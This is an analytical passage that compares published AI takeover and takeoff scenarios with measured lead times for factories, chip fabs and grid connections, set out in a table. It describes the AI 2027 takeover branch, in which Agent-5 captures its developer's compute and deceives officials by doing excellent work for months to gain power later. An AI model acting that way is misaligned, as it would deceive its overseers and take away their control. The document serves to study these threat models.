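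Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* argue that energy, chip supply and the time it takes to build data centers will cap growth. A number of them doubt that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10% a year, because none ever has. That record is a reason for caution, but no past economy had machines that could replace nearly all workers.

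### Industry, capability and cooperation

The table compares what each scenario needs with the lead times that people have measured or estimated.

| Scenario | AI's ability at the start | How it gains compute | Time to the first large physical expansion | Lead time to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, takeover branch | Superintelligence in November 2027 | Captures its developer's compute, then directs people to build | 13 months to a million robots a month | 6 to 10 months to convert one car plant, but about 3 years for all factories to reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year |
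| *AI 2027*, slowdown branch | Speeds up AI research about 20-fold | A government directs firms to hand over existing compute | None needed | None for construction |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Reaches the level of the best human minds by the mid-2030s | Governments and firms supply it under inspection | A few years from the early 2030s | 18 to 38 months to build a fab, plus one to two years to get good yields |
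| Byrnes's single chip | About human level on one chip | Captures abandoned chips, then builds new ones | 19 years to a million robots at one doubling a year | The AI must make new chips before the old ones fail |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Somewhat below human level | Firms build it for profit, and a later AI could capture it | About 4 years for the world economy to double | 40 to 52 months for a grid connection in Texas |
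| Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful and under human control | Firms build it for their own use | Decades | The time organisations need to change how they work |

The takeover branch of *AI 2027* conflicts most clearly with the industrial evidence. If its robot target slipped by three years, to the end of 2031, Agent-5 would still control OpenBrain's compute, and officials would still trust it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, and they date the last plausible chance for people to keep control to December 2027, before the robot zones exist. Slower factories would make the AI depend on people for longer and give people more chances to discover the deception, but they wouldn't prevent the capture, which would already have happened.

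A shortage of chips might also come too late to matter. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* suggests that chipmaking may become the main limit only after the fourth doubling. At one doubling a year from the end of 2028, the fourth would finish at the end of 2032, more than two years after the scenario's attack. Even if industry then stopped growing, the AI could have enough robots to keep itself running, as long as they could also replace its worn-out chips.

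Other disagreements are about what AI will be able to do. Someone could accept every lead time for chips, power and buildings and still believe that software can take AI from expert level to superintelligence in two months, or that a human-level AI can run on one chip. The disagreement about robots falls somewhere in between, since Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots are limited by their bodies or their brains.

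The sharpest disagreement about cooperation is over trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will let an AI make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, which should expose many failures early. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI called Agent-5 passes this kind of test by doing excellent work for months to gain more power later. They think their scenario would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because officials would already want its help against China.

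The takeover branch needs governments to keep the zones open for about two years while people lose their jobs to the AI that runs the zones. Competition with China didn't prevent the pause on data centers in Texas, though politicians there had no superintelligence offering them weapons and cures for diseases in return for permission to build.
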